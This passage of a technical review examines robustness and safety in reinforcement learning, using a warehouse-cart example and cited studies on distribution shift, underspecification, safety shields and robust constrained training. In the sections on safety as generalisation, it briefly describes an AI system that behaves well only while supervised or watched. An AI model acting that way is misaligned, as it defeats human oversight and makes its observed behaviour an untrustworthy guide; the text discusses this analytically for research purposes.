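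A third builder's carts all cut past the stairwell, in every building and on every floor. They follow the fast policy described earlier, under which a cart docks at step 50 but falls in 1% of runs. Their average return is about 60 everywhere and the copies behave alike, but they violate any ban on falls.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they could slip into lava. Without a shield, they reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, although the environment had not changed. In a second grid world, an adversary chased the agent, and the unshielded agent was caught more and more often and earned little. An agent can therefore perform well and still act unsafely, but performance and safety tend to fail together when a violation also prevents the agent from finishing its task.

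The second cart's fault is independent only if we judge distribution shift by the delivered policy alone. A stricter customer could require every policy in the near-optimal set to handle the shift, and the lamp-following copy would then fail that requirement too. The stricter rule would also limit how much the copies' returns could vary. If every copy is within ε of the best return in training and loses at most α elsewhere, no copy can fall more than ε + α below that best return. But the rule would not cover behaviour that the return doesn't measure, such as which of two equally quick aisles a cart takes.

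### Safety as correct generalisation

A system that generalised perfectly might seem to need nothing else. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a simplified argument that many safety failures are failures to generalise:

1. The system presumably did nothing bad in training, or nobody would have deployed it.
2. It did something bad in deployment.
3. The likely cause is therefore a difference between training and deployment, which is a distribution shift.

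Plaut offers this as a useful way to view safety but allows exceptions, most of which concern how the system behaved in training. The builder may have missed a fault because it was rare, or noticed it and judged it acceptable. Either kind of fault can recur at the same rate in deployment without any distribution shift. Plaut also excludes most privacy problems, and harm that arises from interactions between agents that are each safe on their own.

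Attributing a failure to distribution shift has a different weakness: deployment always differs from training in some way, if only in the date, so there is always a difference to blame. Plaut counts it as a shift when a user tricks a language model with an unusual request, and also when an AI system that behaves well under supervision is left unsupervised. Describing these cases as shifts is useful for designing experiments, because a tester can compare behaviour with and without the change. But the term becomes less useful to an engineer deciding what to fix as it covers more kinds of change.

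Perfect generalisation, in the sense of doing the right thing in every situation, includes staying out of the stairwell only if "right" already includes safety. If "right" means earning the highest return, the carts that cut past the stairwell may be generalising perfectly.

Safe training examples do not guarantee that a system will be safe in deployment either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with the invented word "saferous". For any condition E that holds throughout training but stops holding in deployment, a saferous response is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training was also saferous, so the examples fit both rules equally well. If E is "a person is watching", the saferous system is the one Plaut describes, which behaves well only under supervision.

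The examples alone do not determine whether a pipeline learns "safe" or "saferous". Someone has to resolve this underspecification before the pipeline can generalise correctly, perhaps with more varied data or a built-in preference for simpler rules. Perfect generalisation would make the other two requirements redundant only because it would already involve meeting them.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may meet in an open environment, and that the idea of safety must become more nuanced as robots become more capable.

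Research on distribution shift and research on AI safety share many methods. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also serves the safety goal, and in others each field can adapt the other's methods. This overlap is a good reason for researchers in the two fields to work together, but it doesn't show that safety is only a matter of handling shift.

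### Underspecification without shift

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes underspecification as one reason systems are fragile under distribution shift, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may explain why networks fail on unfamiliar data. A stronger claim is that underspecification is just failure under shift, on the grounds that near-optimal systems score equally on the training distribution, so any difference between them can appear only on a different distribution.

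However, models with the same average score can perform differently on particular groups. Suppose two copies of a medical classifier each make 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 900 belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. The first copy misdiagnoses 45 people in the large group and 5 in the small group, or 5% of each. The second misdiagnoses 30 and 20, or about 3% and 20%. The choice of copy matters a great deal to the small group, even though the patient population is the same. D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests include comparisons between such groups, which need only the ordinary test data.

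*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes a similar point about individual patients. If a hospital relies on a single model, some patients receive a diagnosis that depends on the random seed. Such a diagnosis may be correct, but it is still arbitrary because an equally valid model would have given a different one.

The hospital would have a problem even if nothing about its patients had changed. It is mathematically correct to treat the small group as its own distribution and call testing on it a shift, but then testing on any subset of the training data would count as a shift, even if the subset were a single patient.

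Even when there is a real shift, the two problems have different effects. When the best predictor has to rely on a misleading feature, such as the ink marks around skin lesions, identically trained copies should all show the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues point out that underspecification instead predicts differences between the copies. The score of copy i on a stress test can be written as

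score_i = s₀ − Δ + u_i

where s₀ is the score the copies share on ordinary data, Δ is their average fall, and u_i is how far copy i lies above or below the average. For the ResNet-50 classifiers on pixelated images, Δ was far larger than the spread of u_i.

A large Δ with little spread does not rule out underspecification in a broader sense, because several solutions can fit the training data even if every training run produces the same one, as happened with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

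The claim that differences appear only under shift is strongest for policies that behave identically in training. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studies policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but rely on different features internally. Ensembles of these policies withstood distribution shift better than single policies, so the hidden differences mattered once conditions changed. These policies are a much narrower group than the near-optimal set, which also contains policies that earn the same return in visibly different ways.

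### The limits of a safety constraint

The remaining way to reduce the three requirements to one would be to rely on safety constraints alone. If the builder puts every unacceptable outcome in the unsafe region and prevents the system from entering it, nothing unacceptable can happen, however poorly the system generalises and whichever random seed it was trained with. This works only if the builder has listed every bad outcome, the constraints still hold in new conditions, and avoiding harm is all the system needs to do.

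A warehouse cart has to make deliveries as well as avoid harm, and a cart that stays parked to avoid falling down the stairs delivers nothing. The builder could count a failure to dock as a violation of the safety constraint, but the constraint would then include the whole task. Satisfying it in a new building would be just as hard as performing the task there.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses simulated diabetes patients to test whether enforcement still works when conditions change. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For each type of diabetes and age group, eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms trained on a single patient. The safety requirements included spending more than 80% of the time in the target range and keeping a risk index below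 5. The index weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. The policies then treated patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average for the training patients and missed both for the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. CPO, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did not get worse under the shift, but its time in range was low for both groups, at 37% for the training patients and 39% for the new ones. Training on one patient makes this a severe test. The evaluation also covered seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain part of the loss.

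Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to the doses the policy favours, and steers the policy away from doses likely to be unsafe. Among type 2 patients with insulin pumps, time in range under CPO rose by 13.5 percentage points to 95%. The shield's guarantee depends on its predictions, though this result seems to support the idea that a good enough constraint solves the problem. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as dangerously low, and the shield only permits doses for which it predicts at least 80. If the predictions are at most 10 mg/dL too high with probability 1 − α, a permitted dose keeps glucose at or above 70 with at least that probability. The prediction model therefore has to generalise to the new patient, although the policy no longer has to do so by itself. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate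 the model's forecasts.

The shield also works well only with a reasonable policy. For the same group of patients, it raised PCPO's time in range by only 2 points, to 44%. A simpler shield with fixed rules often gave worse results than no shield. Its large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low, and it then recommended food, so the patient's glucose swung up and down.

### How one fault leads to another

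Requirements that are separate in principle can still fail together. On a dry floor, the cart's brakes slow it by 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. Suppose that a wet floor halves its braking to 1 m/s². The stopping distance is then

2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m

A safety check designed for the dry floor will pass a cart travelling at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the stairwell. But even if the cart brakes fully from that moment, it will go over the edge at 1 m/s.

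The training seed may determine whether the cart gets into this position. Suppose a copy trained with one seed starts braking fully 2.5 m from the edge, and a copy trained with another seed starts at 1.5 m. Both stop in time on a dry floor, and if they earn nearly the same return, a held-out test gives no reason to prefer either. On a wet floor, the first stops half a metre from the edge and the second falls. This happens because training did not determine the braking point, the wet floor made the difference matter, and the shield used the wrong stopping distance. An engineer could prevent the fall by correcting the shield or by training every copy to brake earlier.

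*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem with simulated robots. The robots faced changes in friction, mass, gravity and other properties that they could not observe directly. The shield estimates the new dynamics from the robot's recent movements and uses that estimate to predict the result of each proposed action. It leaves a wider safety margin when its recent predictions have been poor. In tests outside the training range, the full method, which also trained the policy to avoid unsafe actions, kept violations low without giving up much return.

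The guarantee is that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ allows for steps on which the shield cannot find a safe action. With δ at 2%, as in the experiments, the limit is about 7% if ε̄ is 5%, and 2% if a safe action always exists. The cart 1.5 m from the stairwell has no safe action left, so the adaptive shield would have to detect the wet floor earlier, at least 2 m from the edge.

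The same accident can also be prevented in more than one way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent crosses a lava lake by a bridge, and the bridge moves by one square after training. The test is meant to measure robustness to distribution shift, although an agent that fails it walks into lava. The agent could sense where the lava is and respond. It could also take a cautious route that stays as far from the lava as possible, which can succeed even if the agent does not notice the change.

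In the wet-floor example, everyone agrees that falling is bad, and the missing information is physical. In Plaut's example of a coffee-making robot, the missing information is about whether an outcome is good or bad. During training, the robot's work surface holds only mugs and ingredients, but in deployment there is also a vase. The training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

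The vase is an example of distribution shift because the robot never saw one in training. The training data also don't specify how to treat a vase, so two robots trained on the same data might treat it differently. Breaking the vase is an unsafe action if the owner values it, which the robot couldn't learn from a more accurate model of physics. If the builder added vases to the training data, the robot might still meet something else unfamiliar, such as a sleeping cat or an unpaid bill. Plaut concludes that the robot needs help from someone who knows the answer.

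A robot can also break a vase because it doesn't understand physics. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks an unfamiliar vase because it doesn't know that vases are fragile. Better predictions would help that robot, but they would not help the coffee robot learn what its owner wants.

### Other divisions of the problem

No single text seems to have introduced the division of robustness into distribution shift, underspecification and unsafe actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift as separate problems, and D'Amour and colleagues published their work on underspecification in 2020. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a similar account, in which robustness includes coping with unfamiliar inputs, exploring safely and knowing what one does not know.

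Xu and colleagues divide trustworthy reinforcement learning into robustness, safety and generalisability. They use "robustness" for coping with disturbances and uncertainty, often in the worst case, and "generalisability" for coping with new environments. Distribution shift, as defined earlier, covers both. Xu and colleagues say that their categories are "not orthogonal", since coping with noisy observations can also be described as generalising to nearby states. They also cite research showing that a policy that is safe without noise may be unsafe under attack.

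Another common division separates specification from robustness. A specification problem occurs when the stated objective differs from what the designer wants, and a robustness problem when the system fails to achieve a correct objective in difficult conditions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* observes that an agent has an incentive to solve robustness problems but not specification problems. A cart that loses reward on wet floors can learn to do better there, but it has no incentive to avoid falls if they don't affect its reward. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds a third category, assurance, which covers whether people can analyse and understand the system.

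The boundary between specification and robustness is not fixed. *Alignment of Language Agents* treats behaviour under distribution shift as a form of misspecification, because the designer may not have worked out what the agent should do in unfamiliar situations. This description fits the coffee robot better than it fits the cart on the wet floor.

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) instead separates goals from capabilities, as Langosco and colleagues later did when they defined goal misgeneralisation. On this view, more robust capabilities are not always an improvement, because an agent that becomes confused may be less dangerous than one that competently pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik admitted that the two dimensions had no obvious measure. A commenter, William_S, suggested inferring the goal that a system appears to pursue in new conditions, then counting how many training steps a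 fresh system needs to pursue it equally well.

These divisions classify the three carts differently:

| Division | Slow on wet floors | Retrained copy follows the lamp | All copies cut past the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, safety, generalisability | Robustness or generalisability | Generalisability, for that copy | Safety |
| Specification, robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Specification |
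| Goals, capabilities | Capabilities | Goals | Neither |

Each division can describe the failure of the lamp-following copy, but none has a category for the same pipeline producing both that copy and the one that worked. The goals-and-capabilities division also doesn't cover the carts that cut past the stairwell, because they competently pursue exactly what they were rewarded for.

Other authors relate safety and robustness in different ways. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define safe reinforcement learning broadly enough to include robust reinforcement learning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls the two "related but distinct". Qi and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and robustness as performing stably under disturbances, attacks and shifts. They consider robustness often necessary for safety but not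 sufficient, since an agent can reliably pursue the wrong objective. It is not always necessary, because a parked cart is safe without it. Qi and colleagues still discuss the two together because many of the same defences serve both.

Distribution shift can be divided further. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts changes in how the policy is implemented as a source of shift, along with the changes in observations, dynamics, starting states and rewards described earlier. It warns that robustness to one source does not establish robustness to the others. For example, a cart that passes every test with dim lights and a lowered camera may still slide on a wet floor.

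## When meeting one requirement makes another harder

Improving a system in one respect can make it worse in another. Training the warehouse cart for the worst floor may make it slower on an ordinary one, and a shield that keeps the cart away from the stairwell also prevents it from learning what the floor there is like. Some of these conflicts follow from the requirements themselves, but builders can reduce those that come from imperfect training methods or too little data.

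### Worst-case training and everyday performance

In ordinary conditions, a policy trained for the worst case can at most match the best policy for ordinary conditions, because by definition no policy does better there.

The size of the loss depends partly on what the system can observe. A cart that can't tell wet floors from dry ones has to drive slowly everywhere, so it earns less on dry floors. A cart with a moisture sensor can adjust its speed and loses nothing. This part of the loss is unavoidable only while the system can't tell the two conditions apart.

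Worst-case training can also cause errors that this argument doesn't predict. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, studied a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network watched for hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another turned readings from a laser rangefinder into one of seven movements. The training objective added a worst-case term to the ordinary loss:

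min_f [(1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i) + λ (1/k) Σ max_{x∈D_i} loss(f(x), z_i)]

The first sum covers the n training examples. Each of the k sets D_i contains inputs for which the builder requires the answer z_i, and λ is the weight of the worst-case term. For the laser network, the sets contained readings with an obstacle less than 20 cm away, and the required answer was any movement except forward. At strictness level 1, three neighbouring laser rays had to detect the obstacle, while at level 2 one ray was enough. Level 3 also covered scenes with more open space around the obstacle.

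| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Test scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed every scenario, but certain readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The other networks provably never did this, yet they failed at ordinary tasks such as following the person down a narrow hallway. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while moving forward, in situations close to the ones the rule covered.

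The gesture network, by contrast, misread two gestures both before and after it was trained to withstand changes of one brightness step per pixel, on a scale of 256. Training it to withstand changes of two steps, which people cannot see, raised the number to 18. These mistakes were spread across all seven scenarios.

The test used one robot in seven scenarios, so a difference of one scenario could be chance, but a fall from seven to none is hard to dismiss. The level 3 network scored only 57.3% on its own training data, so it had not learned the task. Lechner and colleagues assume that the safety rules and the training examples never require different outputs for the same input. If that holds, a good enough network could satisfy both, and the drop in performance comes from the training method. Builders could also enforce this rule with a shield that checks the laser readings directly, without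 changing the network.

Newer training methods have helped only a little. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested them on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, and found that the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs was still an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness. If a method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by ten points and raises it on altered inputs by one point, it improves average accuracy only when an adversary alters more than ten of every eleven inputs. A robot's owner might still accept this tradeoff if mistakes on altered inputs cause crashes and other mistakes only cause delays.

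### Policies at the edge of a safety limit

When taking more risk increases the return, the best policy under an expected-cost limit reaches that limit, as the earlier mixture of fast and slow policies illustrated. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* for policies that can switch between different ways of behaving.

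A policy on the limit has no room for error, so a misleading observation can push it over. Liu and colleagues tested this with an adversary that could slightly shift each number the robot observed without changing the robot's actual state. In one attack, the adversary chose the shifts that would raise the cost most, and in another, those that would raise the reward most. The second attack is dangerous because any policy that earns more reward than the best one within the limit must break the limit. It can also be hard to notice because the robot appears to be doing its job well.

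The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earned reward for following a large circle but had to stay inside an area smaller than the circle. The table gives averages over five training seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed. The "Robust" policies were trained against the reward-raising attack.

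| Task | Standard: reward | Standard: cost | Standard: cost under attack | Robust: reward | Robust: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 0.2 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 1.3 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 123 | 3.0 |

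Under attack, the standard car's reward in the Run task rose from 561 to 625, as expected if it was speeding. The proof does not fully explain these results, because it applies to policies whose average cost equals the limit, but the standard policies had very low costs before the attack. Their agents were probably travelling just below the speed limit or just inside the permitted area, where a slight error repeated at every step adds up to many violations.

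Ordinary sensor noise would probably do less damage than the table suggests, because in most tasks random errors raised costs much less than deliberate attacks of the same size. But training with random errors didn't reliably protect the policies from attack. In the car's Run task, the cost under attack was still 184.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from misreading a single state. The expected cost rises by at most

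2LεC(p + γ/(1 − γ))

where L measures how sharply the policy's choices change with its observations, ε is the largest observation error, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the greatest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They conclude that a safe policy should change smoothly and keep its distance from unsafe states. The formula supports the first recommendation better than the second. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 99 while p is never more than 1, so distance from danger hardly affects the bound.

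Robust training reduced reward by between 11% and 49% compared with the standard policies. A fixed safety margin can reduce reward much less when the builder knows which measurement may be wrong, and by how much. If the cart's sensor can overstate its distance from the stairwell by 0.2 m, the shield can require 1.2 m of clear floor instead of 1 m when the cart is moving at 2 m/s. Some margin is needed as long as sensors make errors, but a more accurate sensor needs a smaller one.

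### Combining worst-case return with worst-case cost

A builder who wants both good performance and safety in changed conditions can put the two demands into one problem:

max_π min_{P∈F} E_P[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to max_{P′∈F} E_{P′}[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

F is the set of transition functions the builder considers possible, and κ is the cost limit. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of the problem, along with a version that considers the worst case only for the cost.

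The formula has both P and P′ because the environment with the lowest return can differ from the one with the highest cost. A thick carpet may give the lowest return because it slows the cart down, while a wet floor may give the highest cost because the cart slides towards the stairs. No floor has both faults, but the builder doesn't know which one the cart will run on, so the policy has to get enough return on the carpet and stay safe on the wet floor.

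Mankowitz and colleagues tested their method on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The system acted only in the original simulation, but at each step the simulator also calculated what would have happened in three altered versions, for example with a longer pole. The algorithm estimated future return and future cost separately, and updated each estimate using the outcome that was worst for that quantity. The final tests used nine or ten alterations not used in training.

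Mankowitz and colleagues compared their method with one that applied the cost limit only in the original simulation. With one underlying learning algorithm, their method raised average return from 673 to 734 and reduced the average excess over the cost limit from 0.18 to 0.10. With another, it raised return from 599 to 752 and reduced the excess from 0.19 to 0.10. Considering the worst case for return alone barely improved safety, leaving the excess at 0.17 and 0.19. An average excess of 0.10 is still far from safe, since the cost limits in four of the tasks were only 0.1 or 0.115. In one walking task, however, the method kept costs so far below the limit that the researchers thought it might be overly conservative.

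Having two worst cases also makes it harder to find the best policy. A common greedy approach picks the best-looking action in each state separately. Suppose the cart may slip at a junction and end up in either the north or the south aisle. In the north aisle it can drive fast, with a return of 10 and a cost of 5, or slowly, with a return of 4 and no cost. In the south aisle it can only drive slowly, with the same return and cost as in the north. One unit of cost counts as much as one unit of return.

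In the north aisle, driving fast looks better because its value is 10 − 5 = 5, while driving slowly gives 4. But if the cart drives fast there, the worst return from the junction is 4, in the south aisle, and the worst cost is 5, in the north aisle, so the combined worst-case value is 4 − 5 = −1. If the cart drives slowly in the north aisle, the value at the junction is 4 − 0 = 4. Driving fast raises the worst-case cost but not the worst-case return, because the worst return is in the south aisle. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a better choice in one aisle could never lower the value at the junction.

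*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) proves that no update rule can both converge to the correct combined value for every policy and let an algorithm find the best policy one state at a time. Greedy methods work when a problem has either uncertain dynamics or constraints, but fail in general when it has both.

They do work in a special case. Suppose that at every step, with probability β, the environment can send the system to any state, and that one of those states is a permanent "fail state" where the system earns nothing and violates every constraint. The fail state is then the worst outcome for both the return and the constraints, so the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one with discount factor γ(1 − β). Planning for a shorter future therefore makes the policy more robust.

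Zhang and colleagues tried this in a car-racing game with limits on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. They lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to β of about 2.6% and 5.3%. The resulting policies kept to the limits better when engine power, inertia, braking or steering changed. Each was a mixture of 25 policies, with one drawn at random for each episode, and any one of the 25 might break the limits if used every time.

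Another method changes recorded experience instead of the environment. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, train two extra networks that alter the recorded result of each action by 2% on average. The first learns the alteration that most reduces future return, and the second learns the one that most increases future cost. If the cart moved 1 m, the first network might change this to 0.98 m and the second to 1.02 m. The robot never carries out these altered movements, so they add no danger during training.

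Queeney and colleagues compared several methods on five simulated tasks under a range of physical changes. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test cases within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered records | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions in training | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
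| Adversary controls 5% of actions in training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation, same feature as in tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different feature | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Worst case over distributions of environments | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

Altering the records usually lowered the reward in the original environment, so the conflict with nominal performance remained. The average reward across all test environments still rose because the policy did better when conditions changed. Domain randomisation earned the highest reward but was less safe, probably because it optimises an average. Using an adversary that controlled 10% of actions achieved about the same safety as altering the records, but the adversary's interference produced the highest costs during training.

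### Blocked actions and missing data

A shield needs evidence about which actions are dangerous, but it also stops the system from collecting that evidence. If nobody has tried an action, the data don't rule out any result, so a shield that assumes the worst has to block it. The system then never takes the action and collects no data on its result.

This can leave a pipeline underspecified. Suppose two copies of the cart behave identically wherever the shield lets them go, but only one would brake for a wet patch by the stairwell. Training behind the shield doesn't favor either copy. The difference is harmless while the shield is on, but matters once someone removes or relaxes the shield.

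Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield entirely from a fixed set of past records, along with a list of safe and unsafe states and of the transitions that are possible. Their method estimates the probability of each result of an action and puts a margin around it:

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of times the action appears in the records, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. The program then calculates each action's worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

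Suppose the builder will allow an action only if its chance of causing a fall is at most 5%, and sets δ at 0.001. Even if no trial ends in a fall, this formula requires about 1,520 trials. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an alternative, requires only 149. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses that interval in a similar method. If the action's true chance of causing a fall is 1 in 1,000, then 1,520 trials would cause about 1.5 falls on average, and 149 trials about 0.15. A better statistical method can therefore ease the conflict considerably, but some trials are still necessary.

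Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four simulated problems: randomly generated mazes of states with traps, a boat above a waterfall, a slippery frozen lake with holes, and a version of Pacman with two ghosts. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shield improved two existing learning methods, most of all when the dataset was small. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the overall average without a shield, at every dataset size. Caution and performance did not conflict much in these tests, partly because every unsafe state carried a negative reward.

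In the frozen lake, caution did make the goal harder to reach when there were few records. The shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more records, they reached it and did at least as well as the unshielded policies.

The records came from reckless behaviour. The policy that collected them acted at random half the time in three of the problems, and 95% of the time in the waterfall problem. This did no damage in a simulation, but a company with real carts would also need such records, and collecting them this way could cause damage.

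The shield also has two weaknesses that more records alone would not remove. Where no action meets the safety threshold, it allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also does not account for risks already taken. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 2% chance of leading to a fall, and the cart comes to ten shortcuts that each carry a 1% risk. The shield permits all ten, although taking them all carries a risk of almost 10%.

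Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the whole run a risk budget. Each action uses part of the budget, and the shield permits only actions whose worst-case risk fits within what remains. They prove that if the true environment lies within the estimated margins, every policy the shield allows keeps the total risk below the limit. The margins had an overall confidence level of 95%.

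The experiments used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With too few samples in a slippery version of Pacman, the margins were so wide that no shield could satisfy the safety limit. As the samples increased, the policies' rewards approached those possible with full knowledge of the environment. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned good rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few. Each training run had only 15 evaluation episodes, too few to reveal rare violations, so the assurance of safety depends mainly on the proof.

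Samples alone cannot rule out an event, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the builder knows which transitions are possible or that the probability of every possible transition is at least some known value. Some outside knowledge is always necessary, but it need not come from dangerous trials. For example, an engineer can measure the cart's braking on a wet floor in an empty hall and apply the result near the stairwell if the two floors are alike. The conflict is unavoidable only if there is no way to get the missing information without taking the dangerous action.

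### Choosing a model by one stress test

Picking the trained copy that does best on one stress test can make another kind of failure more likely. If the scores on two tests follow bell curves, and the chosen copy is z standard deviations above average on test A, its expected score on test B is

mean_B + ρz × sd_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two tests across the copies. The best of 50 copies is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −0.3, choosing it by test A lowers the expected score on test B by about 0.7 standard deviations. With no correlation, the choice has no effect on test B on average, but the chosen copy is as likely to be below average there as above it. Many of D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, with their weak correlations, were close to this case.

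Comparisons between different designs and training methods show clearer reversals, in which the better choice depends on the test or task. Among Lechner and colleagues' laser networks, the standard one does best in the seven driving scenarios, but it can be made to drive into an obstacle. The networks that failed in the hallway do better on a test of that fault. The robot policy with a wrist camera did better than the version without one in Fei and colleagues' camera test, but worse under the observation changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. In Queeney and colleagues' experiments, training with an adversary kept four-legged robots within their safety limits, but altering the records was safer on the other three tasks.

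A builder can avoid relying on one test by setting a minimum score for each and choosing the copy with the largest margin on its weakest test:

max_i min_t (score of copy i on test t − minimum for test t)

The margins need a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations above the minimum. This rule reveals a conflict but may not resolve it. If two tests are uncorrelated, only one copy in 100 will be in the top tenth on both, and a batch of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing one. Training more copies raises that chance. If every copy fails at least one test by a wide margin, the builder will probably have to change the training data or the design.

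## Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations

Stress tests can only cover conditions the builder thought of. A system can still act cautiously in other conditions, but it has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, leave open any question its training did not settle, and choose an action that is safe under every plausible answer.

Suppose the warehouse cart reaches a shiny patch of floor near the stairwell, and the shine may be water or a new coating. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 m to stop on a dry floor and 2 m on a wet one. If it allows 2 m, it is safe in both cases without having to identify the surface. This precaution serves all three requirements, since the patch is a distribution shift, the training data are compatible with either answer, and the extra metre keeps the cart out of the unsafe region.

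Plaut has built a research agenda around this idea, arguing that the alternatives cannot work alone. Training will never cover every situation, and people cannot watch every action of a growing number of systems. A second AI system could watch them instead, but it might misjudge the same unfamiliar situations. Plaut therefore wants systems to ask for help when they are uncertain, so that one person can supervise many of them.

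### Choosing a plan with several models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced a method for self-driving cars called robust imitative planning. It works as follows:

1. The builder trains several models on recordings of expert driving. Each model starts from different random weights and learns from its own random resample of the recordings.
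2. In a new scene, every model scores a candidate plan, which is a path for the next few seconds. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to an expert driving that path.
3. The planner keeps only the plan's lowest score and adds a term for how close the plan ends to the goal.
4. The planner starts from a guess and adjusts the path in small steps to find the plan with the highest total.

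In symbols, the chosen plan is the solution of

max_y [min_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(goal|y)]

where y is the plan, x is the scene and q_k is the k-th model.

Suppose three models score a plan to cut straight across a roundabout at 9, 9 and 1, and a plan to drive around it at 6, 6 and 5. Cutting across has the higher average score, 6.3 against 5.7. But the planner compares plans by their lowest scores, which are 1 for cutting across and 5 for driving around, so it drives around.

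Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that town didn't have. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car reached its destination without breaking a rule or having an accident.

| How the planner scored each plan | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
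| Highest score of several models | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Lowest score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Using several models helped, except when the planner relied on the highest score any of them gave. The test does not show that relying on the lowest score works better than relying on the average, because the two differ by only two to four runs in each column and the average did better on hills.

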